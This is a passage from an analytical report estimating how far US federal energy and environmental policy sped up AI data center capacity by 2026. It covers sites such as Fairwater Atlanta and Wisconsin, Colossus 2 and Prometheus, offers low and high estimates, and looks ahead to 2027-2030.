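Fairwater Atlanta is on a 615-acre campus in Fayetteville owned by the data center developer QTS. It began operating in October 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). QTS built the site, so it presumably arranged the power connection. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to April 2023 and the last of the site's 636 MW to June 2026.

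These dates suggest that federal action played little or no role, although the date of the power contract would be better evidence. FERC's June 2026 orders don't cover the large Southeastern utilities that run their own grids, and none of the plants under the long-running emergency orders is in Georgia.

A data center can start running before its long-term power contract is in place, as the Wisconsin site did. Its supplier, We Energies, the state's largest utility, applied for a special data center rate in March 2025 (Insight on Business, *WE Energies rate request for data centers OK'd*). The first building, with 369 MW of IT power, started on April 16, 2026 (Epoch AI, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*). State regulators announced their decision on the rate eight days later (Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff*, 2026). Microsoft signed a 15-year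 power contract on July 16 (Wisconsin Watch, 2026).

The first building must have used an earlier arrangement, presumably one of We Energies' ordinary rates. Microsoft described the site in June as fully operational and ahead of schedule, according to W.Media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). That description can apply only to the first phase, because Epoch AI expects the completed site to have six times as much power.

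State regulators also made the main decisions about future supply. In May 2025 they conditionally approved almost $1.5 billion of gas plants that We Energies wanted for data center demand (Tomich, 2025, *Wisconsin OKs gas-fired power to offset coal closures, serve data centers*). Those plants were unlikely to be running by April 2026. Under the 2026 rate, data centers can subscribe to new plants, paying for them in return for the electricity and any income from selling the surplus. Regulators removed an option that would have let data centers pay only 75% of the cost.

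### Did the largest sites need federal help?

The table adds Fairwater Wisconsin to the five largest operating sites. Its capacity figures are Epoch AI's latest estimates.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Power supply | When arranged or approved | Sign of a federal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | Turbines in Mississippi | First turbines in summer 2025 | Possible, through turbine rules |
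| New Carlisle | 1,037 | I&M | Planning by June 2024; rate approved February 2025 | None identified |
| Abilene | 824 | Texas grid and ten turbines | Before September 2025 | None identified |
| Prometheus | 676 | Grid and two gas plants | Gas plants approved June and September 2025 | None identified |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | Presumably arranged by QTS | Before October 2025 | None identified |
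| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | We Energies | Before April 2026; new contract July 2026 | None identified |

Abilene has its own substation on Texas's 345-kilovolt network, and its first two buildings were running by the end of September 2025, according to Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* (2026). Its ten turbines were in place by December 2025, a month before the EPA's new turbine standards took effect.

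The important approvals for Prometheus came from Ohio. The state's power siting board approved the first gas plant on June 9, 2025, within about five months of the application, according to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*. It approved the second in September, and construction of each plant began in the month it was approved. Epoch AI counted seven turbines at the first plant in an image from January 18, 2026, three days after the EPA's new standards took effect, so Meta must have chosen and ordered them under the old standards.

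Colossus 2 is the only one of the six where a federal effect looks plausible. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that, as of May 2026, it had no utility power and depended entirely on temporary turbines across the state line. None of the 41 permanent turbines that Mississippi approved in March was in place. xAI told the court that its data centers could not function without the temporary ones.

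Mississippi's environmental regulator made the key decision by letting xAI's turbines run for up to a year without a permit. The lighter emission limits for temporary turbines in the EPA's January 2026 rule may have made it easier for xAI to expand, but the rule did not create the permit exemption, which came earlier. The site grew from 27 turbines with 495 MW of capacity in late 2025 to about 59 turbines with 1.3 GW by mid-May 2026.

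### A low and a high estimate

The low estimate of the federal effect is zero. No data center is known to have started because of a federal action, and under the site test, private or state action plausibly explains why the largest ones started.

The high estimate deliberately uses generous assumptions. For actions that may have saved time at many sites, it uses this formula:

capacity brought forward = capacity added per month × months saved

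| Possible effect | High estimate (GW of IT power) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Old plants kept open | 0.54 | Their average output of 700 MW all let AI sites connect |
| Turbine rules at Colossus 2 | 0.62 | None of the 800 MW of turbines added in early 2026 would have run otherwise |
| Turbine rules at other sites | 0.44 | Every new on-site plant started a month sooner |
| Investor confidence | 0.35 | Every new AI site opened a week sooner |
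| Total | about 2 | |

The first two rows show power supply divided by 1.3 to convert it to IT power. The 700 MW is the plants' average output in the first quarter of 2026, excluding Eddystone and Stanton. The 800 MW is the growth at Colossus 2 between late 2025 and May.

The third row is based on the growth in operating on-site plants, which rose from 2 GW in Cleanview's June count to 4.9 GW in October, or about 0.7 GW a month. At the ratio given earlier, 4.9 GW of generators to 3 GW of IT power, that is 0.44 GW of IT power a month. This row is probably too high, because some of the growth may come from plants that Cleanview had missed before. The growth does not include the turbines at Colossus 2, which were in place before the June count.

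The last row divides the estimated 18 GW of AI chips reaching the United States in 2026 by 52 weeks. The one-week speedup is an assumption, because there are no data on how much sooner federal support led anyone to build.

US AI data centers had about 24 GW of IT power in late 2026, if the world total was 34 GW and 70% of it was in the United States. The high estimate is then:

1.95 GW ÷ 24 GW ≈ 8%

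The world total could have been from 20 to 52 GW, which would put the share between about 5% and 14%. Of the 4.4 GW running at the five largest sites, turbine rules could account for 0.62 GW, or 14%, all at Colossus 2. The error in Epoch AI's site estimates is about as large as this effect, since Colossus 2 alone could be several hundred megawatts larger or smaller than listed.

The total would reach 2 GW only if all four assumptions were true. It is more likely to be below 0.5 GW, which is about 2% of US capacity. Even 0.5 GW would require the turbine rules to have made a real difference at Colossus 2 or at many smaller sites.

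### The best arguments for a larger effect

The retained plants could have mattered more than their average output suggests, because grids need them most when demand peaks. If 80% of their roughly 4.8 GW of capacity was dependable, and all of that 80% allowed new AI sites to connect, they could support about 3 GW of IT power and raise the high estimate by 2.4 GW. But utilities would have had to promise long-term service on the basis of 90-day orders, and some of the plants were broken.

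Federal policy may also have persuaded some owners to cancel closures without an order. This is a stronger argument, because a utility can plan around a plant that its owner intends to run for years. Each gigawatt of coal capacity kept open this way would provide about 0.84 GW at the peak, enough for 0.65 GW of IT power. The high estimate excludes this capacity because the Energy Department's claim to have saved 17 GW doesn't separate the effect of federal policy from that of higher electricity prices. A canceled closure would have helped a data center by 2026 only if a shortage of generating capacity had delayed its connection.

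The first turbines for Colossus 2 could probably have started under the old EPA policy on turbine permits, because they started in 2025 under Mississippi's permit exemption, months before the EPA's new rule and before anyone sued. The Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit over those turbines, but the attempt failed in October 2026. xAI had also brought mobile generators to Memphis in June 2024, under the previous administration, and Colossus 1 started that September. The strongest claim for a federal effect is that a stricter EPA would have stopped Colossus 2 altogether. If so, federal leniency would account for all 1.25 GW of its IT power, and the high estimate would rise by about 0.6 GW.

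The argument about investor confidence is the hardest to test. Federal support may have reassured lenders that the government would not obstruct large projects, but most of the largest sites were already under way. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites broke ground in 2023 and New Carlisle in early 2024, and Amazon announced its $11 billion investment in Indiana that April. Colossus 2 and the northern part of Prometheus are exceptions. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing at Colossus 2 to February 28, 2025.

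Google and Broadcom provided the guarantees for large financings whose terms are public, such as those for Anthropic's data centers and chips. The federal government guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by an AEP subsidiary, but not until October 2025, about four months after I&M began supplying New Carlisle.

Taken together, the five largest sites were about three months behind the forecasts that Epoch AI made in November 2025. This is weak evidence that federal action did not greatly speed up construction, since a large speedup might have opened some large sites earlier than outsiders expected. The evidence is weak because the forecasts may have been too optimistic and may already have reflected federal policy at the time.

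### Could federal policy have reduced computing capacity?

The best argument that federal action reduced frontier compute is that in 2025 the government paused wind farm approvals and cut wind and solar tax credits. A region that lost new plants as a result would have less power for data centers. However, many plants that opened by 2026 had their permits and financing before these changes, which weakens this argument for the period through the end of 2026.

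Lost solar plants would also have had a small effect at the peak. If the policies had kept 5 GW of solar from opening in PJM by the end of 2026, the region would have lost:

5 GW × 0.13 = 0.65 GW of dependable capacity

That could support 0.5 GW of IT power if capacity was the constraint on new connections. The 5 GW figure is illustrative, and there is no evidence that the loss by 2026 was that large.

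The emergency orders may also have reduced electricity supply by tying up transmission capacity and discouraging new plants, but both effects would take years to affect data centers. FERC's rejection of PJM's plan to cut power to some data centers before other customers may have removed a way to connect them sooner, but the decision came in October 2026, so any project it delayed would probably have opened in 2027 or later.

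Published assessments cover parts of this question. NERC assessed summer reliability in the Midwest without the retained plants, the Energy Department counted the coal capacity that stayed open, and the think tank Energy Innovation forecast how the tax changes would affect electricity prices. None of the three converted its results into computing capacity, so the results can only inform an estimate of the federal effect.

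### What could change from 2027 to 2030

Federal action has more room to matter after 2026, because the new rules will be in force and there will be time to build under them. Suppose AI sites keep adding 1.5 GW of IT power a month and FERC's changes save three months at a quarter of them:

1.5 GW × 3 × 0.25 ≈ 1.1 GW

That much more capacity would be running at any given time if chips were available for it. The assumptions are only illustrative, since nobody has yet used PJM's new services or its combined study.

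State regulators and utilities will still make many of the important decisions. Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity for the expansion of Fairwater Wisconsin from Red Oak Ridge, a planned gas plant that We Energies wants to buy for $1.8 billion. The plant still needed state approval in August 2026, Wisconsin Watch reports. State regulators have also let Microsoft subscribe to plants farther away, which could include cheap wind power from Iowa or Minnesota.

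Epoch AI expects another 888 MW of IT power at New Carlisle in March 2028. I&M needs much more supply by then, and in January 2026 Indiana's regulators let it seek up to 4,500 MW of additional capacity, including up to 1,650 MW of new gas turbines. I&M still has to justify each plant, and it will have to wait in manufacturers' long queues for any new turbines.

Federal rules can affect supply years later. Under one of its contracts, I&M will buy 840 MW of capacity from an existing gas plant at Lawrenceburg, Indiana, starting in June 2028. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2024) explains that I&M and the plant's owner chose a six-year term partly because carbon rules proposed in 2023 might have required expensive changes in the 2030s. Weaker carbon rules could make such contracts easier to extend, but they would not make this plant available sooner.

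Gas plants for new sites could benefit more directly from the partial repeal of the carbon standards. Entergy, a utility in Louisiana, plans a 2,262 MW gas plant beside Meta's Hyperion data center, according to Grid Status. If the plant runs most of the time, the repeal could spare Entergy the cost of carbon capture. Entergy had planned the plant before the repeal took effect in November 2026, so the repeal may lower the plant's future costs more than it speeds up construction.

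A few projects will directly need a federal decision. The northern Indiana utility NIPSCO plans to supply other Amazon data centers from 2027, rising to as much as 2.4 GW by the end of 2032. It would buy the power from an affiliated company, and FERC must approve that purchase, Megaproject reports. Amazon has until March 2029 to decide whether to reduce the total by 1.2 GW, so approval doesn't guarantee the full amount of computing.
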